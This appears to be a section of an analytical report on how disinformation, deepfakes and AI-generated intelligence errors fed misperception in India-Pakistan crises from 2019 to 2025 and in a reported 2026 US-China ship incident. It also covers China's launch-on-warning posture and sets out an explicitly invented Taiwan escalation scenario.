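India has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, but Pakistan has refused to make the same promise. In January 2002 General Khalid Kidwai, who ran Pakistan's nuclear programme, told visiting Italian scientists that Pakistan might use them if India took a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its land or air forces, strangled its economy or destabilised it politically. Yusuf and Zeb find this list reassuring because the circumstances are extreme. An Indian planner could also find it worrying, because Kidwai did not say how much territory or economic pressure he meant.

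Both countries would have to take several steps to prepare a nuclear weapon for use, which gives an adversary more warning than missile flight times suggest. Yusuf and Zeb find no public evidence that Pakistan began those steps in any of the five crises they studied. Yusuf was Pakistan's national security adviser from 2019 to 2022, so he knows the system well but is not neutral. Missile tests can make such preparations harder to recognise, because an analyst who sees a launcher on the road has to decide whether it is part of another test or a first step towards use. In May 2002 Pakistan tested three types of nuclear-capable missile within four days. Yusuf and Zeb describe such tests as "noise", meant to put India and the United States on notice.

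News media add false reports to this ambiguous evidence. *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a Pakistani study, describes an earlier network of more than 265 fake media outlets that spread anti-Pakistan stories, which an Indian news agency amplified. It also criticises Pakistan's government, which had blocked X (formerly Twitter) for about a year before restoring access in May 2025 and praising Pakistani users for countering Indian propaganda.

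### Balakot, 2019

On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir. Twelve days later Indian aircraft bombed what India called a militant training camp near the Pakistani town of Balakot. India's foreign secretary said the strike had killed a very large number of militants, and Indian media put the figure at about 300. Pakistan said the bombs had landed on a wooded hillside and killed nobody.

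Satellite analysts mostly supported Pakistan's account of the damage. DFRLab located impacts among the trees and saw no damage to the nearby buildings. Reuters published commercial satellite images from 4 March that showed at least six buildings of the religious school at the site still standing, with no obvious holes in their roofs. The images showed details as small as 72 centimetres. Indian officials replied that the bombs were designed to pierce a roof and explode inside, leaving only a small hole. Pakistan did not take foreign journalists to the school until April, so sceptics could suspect a clean-up.

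The images are strong evidence that the strike did not flatten the camp, but they could not show who had been inside. Image-recognition software would have had the same limitation. Even if it had reported "no visible structural damage", each government could have kept its own version. The uncertainty may even have helped both governments, since India could tell its public that it had punished the militants while Pakistan could say it had lost nothing. Pakistan still retaliated the next day, sending its own aircraft, shooting down an Indian fighter and capturing the pilot. During the same clash, an Indian air-defence crew mistook an Indian helicopter for an enemy aircraft and shot it down, killing six airmen and a civilian.

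India then threatened missile strikes to get the pilot back, according to War on the Rocks. Mike Pompeo, then US Secretary of State, describes a more dangerous misperception in his 2023 memoir *Never Give an Inch*. He writes that an Indian counterpart told him Pakistan had begun preparing its nuclear weapons. Pakistan's army chief denied this and believed India was preparing its own. By Pompeo's account, American diplomats needed a few hours to persuade each side that the other was not. The account flatters him, and nothing public confirms it, but it is consistent with Yusuf and Zeb's finding that Pakistan made no known preparations. If both are right, each government wrongly believed the other was preparing its nuclear weapons.

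### India's accidental missile, 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, Pakistani air-defence operators detected a fast object taking off near Sirsa in northern India. It was an unarmed cruise missile, which press reports identified as a BrahMos, a supersonic type that India developed with Russia. According to Pakistan's military, it first flew towards an Indian firing range, then turned and crossed the border. It travelled 124 kilometres through Pakistani airspace in under four minutes and crashed near Mian Channu, damaging property but killing nobody.

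The next day Pakistan's military said the object was probably a missile and certainly unarmed, and demanded an explanation. India said nothing in public until 11 March, when it blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. It later dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because an initial assessment suggested something was wrong.

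Pakistan has not published that assessment, but the circumstances suggested an accident. There was no crisis, and an attacker would have had little reason to send a single missile, as Petrov had reasoned about five missiles. The missile had crashed without exploding before anyone could have approved a response, so Pakistani leaders could take their time deciding whether to retaliate. In a crisis they would have had more reason to suspect an attack, and more missiles might have been on the way.

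### May 2025: from Pahalgam to the first strikes

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day India suspended the treaty that divides the waters of the Indus rivers. On 24 April Pakistan said it would treat any diversion of water as an act of war, according to the chronology in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025). When an Indian minister suggested scrapping the same treaty in 2002, Pakistan responded by pointing to Kidwai's economic red line.

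The first widely shared deepfake, a video of Donald Trump threatening to "erase Pakistan" if it attacked India, was on X by 1 May, before the fighting began. Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites it linked to militants and avoided Pakistani military targets. Pakistan said it had shot down six Indian aircraft, and Stimson finds evidence for up to four. The same day, rumours spread on X that Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, had lost power in a coup.

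India did not confirm that it had lost any fighters until almost a month after the fighting began. When CNN asked Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, for evidence of the losses, he said it was all over social media. Many of the crash pictures then circulating came from older accidents, but his main claim was at least partly true, so an analyst who rejected it because of the pictures would have been wrong.

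### 8 and 9 May: a false confession and a port "in ashes"

On 8 May a deepfake showed Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two JF-17 fighters. Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video* traced the images to a December 2024 press conference. A detection tool scored the audio as 99% AI-generated and the images as 3%, so someone who checked only the images could have concluded that the video was real. The Times of India, The Statesman and other outlets reported the admission as fact, then deleted or rewrote their stories.

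That night Indian television reported much larger events. At about 11 p.m. Indian time, a Hindu nationalist account on X announced that the whole port of Karachi was in ashes. Just before midnight, according to Geo News' *Washington Post examines disinformation in Indian media amid war with Pakistan*, a journalist at one Hindi-language channel messaged colleagues that the navy could attack imminently. Another replied "Karachi", and within minutes the channel was reporting a strike on the port. ISD's *Missiles and misinformation* (2025) counts at least ten Indian news channels that made the claim. Other channels announced that Indian forces had taken Islamabad and that Munir was under arrest.

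On 9 May a post on the port's own X account reported heavy damage from an Indian strike. The port later blamed hackers. An analyst would have found this post the most persuasive of all, because a victim's admission normally counts as independent confirmation.

People on X also asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether such claims were true. ISD found that Grok could not keep up and verified some claims only days later. In one case, Grok answered that the two sides' conflicting accounts made the situation complex. The main correction on X came from Community Notes, short rebuttals that users write and rate. *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025) examined 437 misleading posts about the conflict and found notes on only 73, or 17%.

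The figures below combine that study with ISD's. Each view count covers a single post, not the total reach of the claim.

| False item | Views | Correction | Known use by officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump threatens to "erase Pakistan" (1 May) | 793,300 | Note in under 24 hours | None |
| Old crash photo shown as a newly downed Rafale (6 May) | 611,300 | Note in 10 minutes, later removed | None |
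| Video-game clip in a war montage (8 May) | 2.4 million | Note after more than 20 hours | Pakistan's government posted it |
| Chaudhry admits losing two jets (8 May) | 824,800 | Fact-checks by 9 May, but no note on the post | None |
| Karachi port "in ashes" (8 May) | 2 million | No note on the post | An Indian minister shared a similar claim |
| AI image of Rawalpindi's stadium in ruins | 9.6 million | No note when researchers checked | None |

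Whether a false claim was corrected depended partly on its form. A post that used footage of a plane crash in Philadelphia to illustrate the false story that Karachi's port had burned got a corrective note within 40 minutes, presumably because anyone could find the original footage. The same claim got no note when it was made in words alone.

### 10 May: was Pakistan's nuclear command meeting?

Early on 10 May India struck Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan, near the army's headquarters in Rawalpindi. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether a BrahMos missile heading for that base carried a nuclear warhead. India describes the missile as conventional, while Pakistani officials say it can also carry a nuclear warhead. Sanaullah had a political interest in making India look reckless, but the problem he described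 was real, because radar can track a missile but not identify its warhead, and AI would not change that. Whoever made the judgement had to rely on what they already believed about India's aims.

Pakistan then announced its own operation against Indian bases. The Daily Star's *Pakistan PM calls meeting of body that oversees nuclear arsenal* reported the military's statement that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority. By 1:33 p.m. Indian time, Firstpost's *'No meeting has happened'* (2025) was reporting that Asif had contradicted the military, saying that no meeting had taken place and none was planned. The Sun Malaysia's fuller account quoted him as calling the nuclear option "a very distant possibility". Asif had answered a fake Israeli threat with a nuclear warning in 2016, but this time he was more reassuring than the military.

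The contradiction has several possible explanations. The government may have planned a meeting and dropped it, or the army and the minister may not have spoken. Pakistan may also have wanted to alarm Washington and then calm everyone down, which would fit the pattern Yusuf and Zeb describe. The US Secretary of State was telephoning both sides that day to urge restraint. Jervis's work suggests that an adversary would be too quick to assume the contradiction was planned. An AI summary could make matters worse by keeping only one of the statements, as GPT-5.2 usually did with contradictory news articles. An Indian leader might then read the announcement of a nuclear meeting but not the denial, or the reverse.

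The two governments stopped fighting later that day. Stimson judges that open nuclear signalling was lower than in many earlier crises between them.

### The Kirana Hills rumour

After the ceasefire, a rumour spread widely on social media that India had attacked nuclear weapons at Kirana Hills, where Pakistan reportedly has a nuclear installation, and caused a radiation leak. On 12 May the Indian air force denied having struck the hills. Around midnight several prominent Indian accounts posted nearly identical claims of a medical emergency in Pakistan, with hospital photographs from the COVID-19 pandemic. The next day a forged Pakistani "Radiological Safety Bulletin" seemed to confirm the leak. Alt News' *Viral memo confirming radiation leak in Pakistan is fake* lists several verified accounts that shared it. An Indian website also ran a story on the speculation.

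On 15 May the International Atomic Energy Agency said that no nuclear facility in Pakistan had leaked radiation, as Scroll's *No radiation leak at any Pakistan nuclear facility, says global atomic agency* reported. The statement came three days after the Indian air force denied striking the hills. It settled the rumour of a leak but not the rumour of a strike, because a bomb could hit a hillside without releasing any radiation. In July Damien Symon, who analyses satellite images, pointed to what he thought was an impact mark on the hills, but such a mark would not show that anyone had aimed at nuclear weapons.

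No official is known to have acted on the rumour. Pakistani officers could have checked the site themselves, so foreigners were the most likely to be misled. If the story had spread on 9 May, an Indian or American analyst who believed it might have expected Pakistan to disperse its remaining weapons, and then interpreted any launcher movement as confirmation.

### What reached the public, and what reached decisions

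Officials on both sides spread falsehoods. Kiren Rijiju, an Indian cabinet minister, shared a picture of a 2023 naval drill that news outlets had presented as an attack on Karachi. Chaudhry, the spokesman impersonated in the deepfake, claimed on television that Indian missiles had landed in India near Amritsar. Stimson thinks this claim was fiction. In the Senate after the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, quoted a supposed Daily Telegraph front page praising his country's air force. Geo News' *Fact-Check* found that the page appeared to be AI-generated and that the newspaper had never published it.

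In these cases, officials used false material in public argument, some of them perhaps knowing that it was false. There is no public record of either government ordering a strike, moving a nuclear weapon or calling the command authority because of a fake, though such a record might well be secret. There is still reason to think the fakes had little effect on military decisions, because most of them concerned things the threatened government could see for itself, such as whether Pakistan still held Islamabad.

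The false reports could still have misled them about what India wanted. The stories of a captured capital, a ruined port and a coup resembled three of Kidwai's four conditions for nuclear use. Global Voices' *Fake visuals, defamed civilians, and fabricated wars* (2026) relays allegations that news anchors received unverified "leaks" from WhatsApp groups linked to the Indian government, and that an unnamed Indian security official called misinformation a deliberate tactic. A Pakistani analyst who suspected government involvement could have taken the broadcasts as a sign that New Delhi was preparing its public for a much larger war.

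The effects on the public are easier to document. Several Indian channels called Qari Mohammad Iqbal a terrorist until the local police rejected the story. He was a teacher killed by shelling in Indian-administered Kashmir. After the ceasefire, India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, received so much online abuse that he locked his account on X. Joyojeet Pal, who studies social media, warns in Hindi (2025), in *Pal*, that nationalist feeling online can force governments into aggressive decisions. Public anger may have made the ceasefire harder to accept, but both governments stopped fighting less than two days after Indian channels had announced the fall of Islamabad.

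### What the two militaries say about AI

India has said more than Pakistan about its military AI. In July 2022 its defence minister unveiled 75 AI products for the armed forces, some for surveillance and intelligence. In October 2025 Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni said the army had used AI during the May fighting to combine data from many sensors into one picture and to help identify threats. Pakistan's air force opened a Centre of Artificial Intelligence and Computing in 2020 to develop AI for its operations. These are the militaries' own descriptions, and outsiders have no published error rates to check them against. Neither country has said that it uses AI to assess nuclear threats.

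Sensor data of this kind reveals little about intentions. In May, the two governments had to judge each other's intentions from television reports, contradictory statements and missiles whose purpose was uncertain.

Pakistan's government has openly criticized military AI. Asif told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that AI lowers the threshold for using force and leaves less time for diplomacy. He also complained that one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions and dual-capable cruise missiles against another, referring to India's use of them against Pakistan in May. His speech was partly an accusation against a rival with a larger military budget, but Indian analysts share some of the concern. Sethi, for example, includes shorter decision times among the ways AI could lead to escalation. Sethi considers the spread of military AI irreversible but thinks deliberate policy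 can manage the risk.

SIPRI researchers Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that a state that fears for its retaliatory forces may adopt a launch-on-warning posture. If Pakistan concluded that Indian AI could find its launchers, it might keep some of them ready to fire. It would then lose much of the time its preparatory steps now provide.

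### Noise that a model could learn to ignore

Indian and Pakistani analysts agree more about nuclear signals than their governments do. Yusuf and Zeb call the episodes crises in a nuclearised environment rather than true nuclear crises. The former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood also finds that the two sides rely on "rhetorical noise" instead of raising alert levels. But he is less comfortable with the result, writing in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* that the two governments do not use their channels for dialogue in crises and so need outsiders to help them de-escalate.

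This shared finding creates a problem for any model trained on the region's history. Nuclear threats and missile tests never led to nuclear use in past cases, so the model would learn to classify them as harmless and could miss the first real preparation for a nuclear strike. A model trained on Cold War alerts might instead report a routine missile test as a step towards war. Human analysts face the same difficulty, but they can at least consider how the current crisis differs from earlier ones.

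BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) draws on earlier work that attributes past de-escalation to "mutual confidence", meaning each side's trust that the other will not force it into a humiliating defeat or go nuclear. The false stories of May 2025 described such a defeat. They may do more damage in the next crisis than in the last, because both publics, and perhaps some officials, still disagree about what happened. Pervaiz's *One Year After Pahalgam* (2026) compares the rival accounts and their implications for a future confrontation. New Delhi says it called Pakistan's nuclear bluff, according to War on the Rocks, while Pakistan celebrates the aircraft it shot down. If each government believes it won, each may expect the other to back down sooner next time.

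## What has AI-assisted intelligence done between the United States and China?

Around May 2026, American forces reportedly prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false report from inside their own military, which an analyst had produced with a chatbot. Most of the false reports in South Asia in May 2025 had come from television channels and social media. The ship incident is the clearest public case of an AI system's mistake reaching commanders who were dealing with a nuclear-armed rival, though almost everything known about it comes from one news story.

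### From a cargo manifest to aircraft in the air

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes the episode, which took place that spring during the American war with Iran. According to *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (Israel National News), which retells CNN's account in detail, it began with intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's manifest, the list of goods on board.

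An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess the material. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

CNN's account doesn't explain how the chatbot went wrong. It may have invented an item that wasn't on the manifest, or misjudged a real one. Vacuum pumps and high-strength aluminium, for example, have both civilian and nuclear uses. American analysts made a similar misjudgement in 2002, when they concluded that Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. The tubes were for rockets. A colleague with the manifest could have caught an invented item in minutes, but catching a bad inference from a real item might have taken an expert on nuclear equipment. As Jervis would have predicted, the mistake was also easier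 to believe because a nuclear cargo fitted what officers already expected while the United States was fighting a war over Iran's nuclear programme.

The analyst then had AI rewrite this conclusion in the usual format for intelligence reports and sent it out. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that military decision-makers are used to treating documents in this format as reliable. The first answer had looked like a chatbot's, but the rewritten version gave readers no obvious sign of where the claim came from, much as KGB headquarters could not tell that a top-priority cable from London was based on a newspaper story.

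Four people told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already airborne. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials rechecked the intelligence, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* reports that they found the error by going back to the original data. NORAD's officers had done the same in 1979, when they contacted the radar stations instead of trusting their screens.

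In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi stated that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement would not have covered this case, because people handled the chatbot's claim at every stage and the chatbot gave no orders.

### What is still unknown about the ship

CNN's sources were anonymous, and neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii answered its questions. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* later quoted an unnamed defence official who neither confirmed nor denied the story. The official said that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs".

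Many outlets repeated the account within days, but they add little evidence because they all relied on CNN. Some also changed details. The headline of TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* changed components of a weapons programme to "nuclear arms on board", and Campbell (2026), in *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, called the planned boarding an attack. Journalists made these changes while shortening a single article, and a caveat can disappear from an intelligence summary in the same way.

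The versions differ on how the chatbot got the secret signals intelligence, which could help to identify the tool. Most say the chatbot itself drew on intelligence held by the government, which would mean it was connected to classified data and was probably a government system. But The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst gave it the secret material. That would also be possible with a commercial chatbot, though it would be a serious breach of security. CNN could not establish which kind it was. The difference may matter little for accuracy, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

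CNN also could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and the ship's name and the date have not become public. It is unknown whether a commander had already given the final order to board. If the military always reviews the evidence before such an order, its normal procedure caught the error, though very late. If the error was caught only because one officer happened to become suspicious, the same report could have gone unchallenged on another day.

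Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked inspectors general (internal watchdogs) to investigate, but no findings are public. Their letter, as quoted in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, says Special Operations Command Pacific distributed the false report, but retellings of CNN's story say only that the manifest intelligence came from that command.

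The letter also includes questions about an American strike in Minab, Iran, for which an AI targeting platform reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. The Decoder, apparently describing the same strike, reports that the military missed a note identifying a target as a school. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first central AI office, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. AI may not have been the main cause, since people working from the same old data could have chosen the same target. But if the reports are right, the correct information existed for both the strike and the ship, and officials looked at it in time only for the ship.

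### Did the report "almost start a war"?

One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". Perfil more cautiously says it is impossible to tell from the public evidence whether a clash would have followed. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* goes much further than the source and writes of World War III.

A similar mistake in 1993 did not lead to war. The United States said it had intelligence that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed the ship for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found no such chemicals. China was furious, and Washington refused to apologise. The two countries also settled deadly incidents through diplomacy. American bombs killed three Chinese journalists at China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and a Chinese pilot died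 in 2001 when his fighter collided with an American surveillance plane.

A boarding would also have exposed the mistake, because the Americans would have opened the containers. The danger was that before they did, a crew member could have resisted and been shot, or a Chinese warship could have come to help. China keeps a naval escort force in the region, and its commander would have had to decide whether the Americans wanted only this ship or were starting to blockade Chinese trade.

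Invented numbers can illustrate how far a boarding is from nuclear use. Suppose there was a 20% chance of deaths during the boarding, a 10% chance that deaths would lead to fighting between the two militaries, and a 5% chance that the fighting would lead to a nuclear threat. The chance of a nuclear threat would then be 1 in 1,000, and the chance of nuclear use would be lower still. If the same chatbot error led to the same boarding during a confrontation over Taiwan, the three figures might be 50%, 50% and 20%, and the chance of a nuclear threat would be 5%, or fifty times as high.

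If CNN's sources are right, there is good reason to think the report almost caused a serious incident. The claim that it almost caused a war rests on one person's judgement, and the history of such incidents counts against it.

If someone had died, an explanation might not have helped much. Governments tend to assume that a rival's mistakes are deliberate. Washington blamed its 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on faulty maps and databases, but many people in China still believe it was intentional. Beijing could easily have found it even harder to believe that a chatbot had misread the manifest.

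### More users than checks

American intelligence agencies had reasons to want these tools. Fortune (2024) described an early project that used AI to analyse unclassified data on Chinese fentanyl trafficking and far outperformed human-only analysis. Searching trade data for illegal drugs is similar to searching a manifest for nuclear components. In both tasks, software that flags more shipments is more useful only if enough of the flags are correct.

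Adoption then became much faster. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial AI models. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an "Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy". According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the memo announcing it called for giving three million military and civilian personnel access to leading models, at every level of classification. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. It is unclear whether the analyst used GenAI.mil for the ship report.

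At this scale, even rare errors add up. Most of the prompts probably concerned routine office work, but if there were 30 million and one in a million put a false claim into an intelligence report, there would be 30 such reports in five months. One of CNN's sources said that hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. As with deepfakes, the public is more likely to hear about the errors that someone caught.

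In April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said the agency had used AI to produce its first intelligence report written without human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). He expects "AI co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. Writing a report without an analyst removes a chance to catch errors like the chatbot's in the ship case, which the analyst there missed.

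Several officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, with no single standard for verifying what the tools produce. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* also reports their complaints that AI has increased the pressure on analysts to work faster and that younger analysts are more likely to trust it without enough scrutiny. The complaint about younger analysts is an impression that nobody has measured. In the West Point experiment, young cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians of about the same age, although the task in that experiment was much easier to check.

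The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found similar gaps in a report of 14 October 2026. It surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four of the projects said their requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems in use. Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office responsible for the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. The office's working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025,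 according to The Vanguard USA's *GAO*.

The GAO's sample of ten projects was small, and some were at an early stage. The GAO did not examine the ship report. A fully staffed office might not have prevented that report, since ten people could not check what over a million users write. But they could have written the common verification standard that officials said was missing.

### China's launch-on-warning posture and its own chatbots

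The false ship report never reached China's nuclear forces, but a similar error in a worse crisis might. Those forces are also changing, which leaves less time to correct mistakes. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It traditionally kept a small force that would absorb an attack and retaliate later, so it had little need for minute-by-minute warning.

The US Defense Department has reported for several years that China is moving part of its force towards launch on warning, which the Chinese military calls "early warning counterstrike". According to the department's December 2025 report, China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos, and its infrared satellites could reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. These are a rival's estimates, and China publishes little that outsiders could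 use to check them. But the Chinese military's own Academy of Military Science wrote in a 2013 textbook that China could launch once it had confirmed an enemy nuclear launch, before the warheads arrived, and that this was consistent with its promise not to strike first.

It is consistent only if the warning is true, because a leader who sincerely means to retaliate will start a nuclear war if the warning is false. China's leaders would also have only 11 minutes to meet, decide and transmit an order if a submarine's missile took 15 minutes to arrive and the alert took four. SIPRI thinks China may require a collective decision, which would use up more of that time.

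New warning systems also tend to have faults that their designers did not foresee. The American radar at Thule reported the Moon as an attack within days of entering service, and the Soviet satellites that gave Petrov a false alarm had been in service for about a year. China may have had false alarms too, but it has not disclosed any, so outsiders cannot judge how well its officers handle them.

Much less is publicly known about AI in this system. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study for the US State Department, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) thought the United States, Russia and China would probably all explore nuclear uses of AI as they competed for an advantage. The evidence about ordinary intelligence work is better. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them from the same military academy, described ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions built on an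 early version of the American company Meta's Llama model. They did not show that any Chinese unit used it. But if analysts in both countries rely on adapted commercial models, a Chinese analyst could make the same mistake about an American ship.

Chinese analysts quoted in *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, treated the ship report as evidence that the two countries need to cooperate on AI safety. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), Shen Yi of Fudan University said that AI appeals to the American military because it speeds up analysis, but becomes risky when speed takes precedence over verification. The newspaper has an interest in making American forces look reckless, but American officials and senators have made much the same criticism.

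Chinese strategists have also long feared that American surveillance, precision weapons and missile defences could together leave China unable to retaliate. AI that found mobile launchers more quickly would add to that fear, and so strengthen China's case for launch on warning.

### Chinese companies that track American forces

Chinese leaders may also form beliefs about American forces from commercial intelligence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Jing'an, a Chinese firm that claims to have cross-checked huge amounts of ship and flight data between late January and early February 2026. The firm says it located more than 100 American warships and dozens of military aircraft and recorded over 100,000 movements. It also claims to have tracked B-52 bombers on patrols near Venezuela in October 2025.

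American officials and former analysts doubt that such firms can penetrate US stealth communications, but the firms' growth worries them. Jing'an also has a commercial reason to exaggerate. OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Expose U.S. Military Movements During Iran Conflict* (2026) says the work of such firms led the United States to ask for a halt to the distribution of satellite imagery. That summary was generated by AI, so it needs checking against the original reporting.

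A firm like this could mislead Beijing even if its software worked well. A company that relied on ship data could have reported the false tracks that Bergman found as if they were real. Comparing ship data with flight data would not necessarily expose a false track, because a warship can sail without aircraft nearby. The tracks also don't show purpose. A B-52's route looks the same whether it carries nuclear or conventional weapons.

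The firms' claims could affect Washington too. If American commanders believed that China could follow every carrier, they might move ships earlier in a crisis or try to blind China's sensors. If the claims were exaggerated, they would be taking these risks to escape surveillance that did not exist. Limiting access to satellite imagery might protect American forces, but it would deprive outside analysts of the kind of pictures Bergman used to expose the forgeries.

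### A scenario: the same error in a Taiwan crisis

The Arms Control Association warns that AI in and around nuclear command may give leaders false confidence in their information. It wants governments to examine conventional platforms and sensors as well as nuclear systems. The following invented scenario shows how an error in conventional intelligence could matter. In it, China has begun stopping ships bound for Taiwan, and the United States has sent two aircraft carriers to the area.

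A Chinese train delivers sealed containers of conventional warheads to a base for DF-26 missiles, which can carry conventional or nuclear warheads and reach the American island of Guam. An American analyst with an hour to report asks a chatbot to compare the train's manifest with some intercepted calls, and the chatbot wrongly identifies the cargo as nuclear. The analyst has AI put this into the standard format: "Nuclear warheads have reached a DF-26 brigade."

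As a precaution, the American commander orders the bombers on Guam to take off and disperse so that a missile strike cannot destroy them on the ground. Within the hour, a Chinese company posts the aircraft's tracks and calls them nuclear bombers. Officers in Beijing know that the train carried ordinary supplies, so they see no reason for the Americans to be afraid. They conclude that the bombers may be preparing to attack, and China sends its mobile nuclear launchers into the countryside. American satellites photograph the launchers, and the pictures seem to confirm the report about the train.

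Suppose American analysts had initially thought there was a 2% chance that China was preparing to use nuclear weapons, and had treated the report and the dispersal as each ten times more likely if it was than if it wasn't. The report would raise their estimate to 17%, and the dispersal would then raise it to 67%. The estimate should have stayed at about 2%, because the report was false and the dispersal was a reaction to the American bombers.

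Suppose an officer rereads the intercepts and withdraws the report. If the analysts removed only that item, their estimate would fall from 67% to 17%. They would still be counting the dispersal as evidence, although it would not have happened without the false report. China's launchers would also still be in the countryside. Calling off the boarding ended the matter with the real ship, but here the correction would come after the error had changed what China was doing.

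The Americans also could not settle the question by opening a container, as they could have on the ship. A conventional strike on the DF-26 base would destroy the evidence, and China might interpret the strike as an attack on its nuclear forces. If China's new warning satellites gave a false alarm that night, its leaders would have several reasons to believe it.

The scenario may exaggerate how easily one report would be believed. In a crisis over Taiwan, many analysts would be watching the same base, whereas few may have been interested in one cargo ship. China also normally stores its nuclear warheads separately under special guard, so a specialist would expect to see those guards and their vehicles. Their absence would be good evidence against the report, if someone checked for them before the bombers took off.

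After that, the Americans would have to persuade Beijing that they had moved nuclear-capable bombers because of a misread train manifest. They could use the AI-incident channel the two governments announced in September 2026. Chinese officials who remembered the ship might find the explanation more believable, since the same thing had reportedly happened before. They might also wonder what other information about China the Americans had received from their software that night.

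## Could AI reduce misperception, and which safeguards would help?

In the Taiwan scenario a chatbot caused the error, but an AI system used to check the report, rather than write it, might have detected that the warheads' special guards were missing. People who favour using AI in warning and intelligence expect it to correct many such errors.

### The favourable case

Like Chris McGuire, Agahi sees benefits in using AI for early warning. Satellites and radars may collect more data in a crisis than analysts can process, and AI could combine the sources and point out what does not fit. It could also compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of earlier launches. A missile's heat changes in a typical pattern as it climbs and drops its stages, unlike the sunlight on clouds that set off Petrov's alarm.

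Software has already exposed forgeries in other fields. Bergman's program found far more false warship tracks than one person could have checked by hand. A detection tool detected the AI-generated voice in the fake Pakistani confession but missed the altered images.

Analysts could also use AI to test their assumptions. The American review board recommended in 1990 that analysts set out every plausible explanation. Few have time to do this in a crisis, but a language model could draft the list for each report in a minute. Claude's early caution about the warning in Payne's game suggests that a model can sometimes cast doubt on evidence too.

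None of this evidence comes from a nuclear warning system, and no government has published how often software like Northrop Grumman's makes mistakes. Agahi also doubts that AI can judge whether a launch is a real threat, because that judgement depends on the political and military context. The case that AI could reduce misperception therefore rests on good results in easier tasks and a reasonable hope that they will carry over to nuclear warning.

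### Who gets the minutes that AI saves?

Faster processing protects a leader only if somebody uses the saved time to look for mistakes. Suppose officers need three minutes on average to resolve a false warning, a figure within the range in Barrett and colleagues' model, and have the same chance of resolving it in each minute it stays open. After three minutes of checking, 37% of false warnings would remain open. If AI saved two minutes and officers used them for more checking, the share would fall to 19%. If commanders instead made the deadline two minutes earlier, it would stay at 37%.

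Armed forces have reasons to prefer the earlier deadline. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, says China's military wants AI so it can act faster than its adversaries. According to Agahi, AI greatly reduced the time American forces needed for targeting in the 2026 war against Iran. But the faster process did not catch the mistake behind the strike on the school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

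For AI to reduce misperception, the software also has to make different mistakes from the people and sensors it checks, and officers need access to the original data. The wording of the question matters too, because the models in *Intelligence Without Integrity* often produced the conclusion that the prompt favoured. A standing instruction to list both peaceful and hostile explanations would be safer than a question written by a worried official during a crisis.

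### One false report

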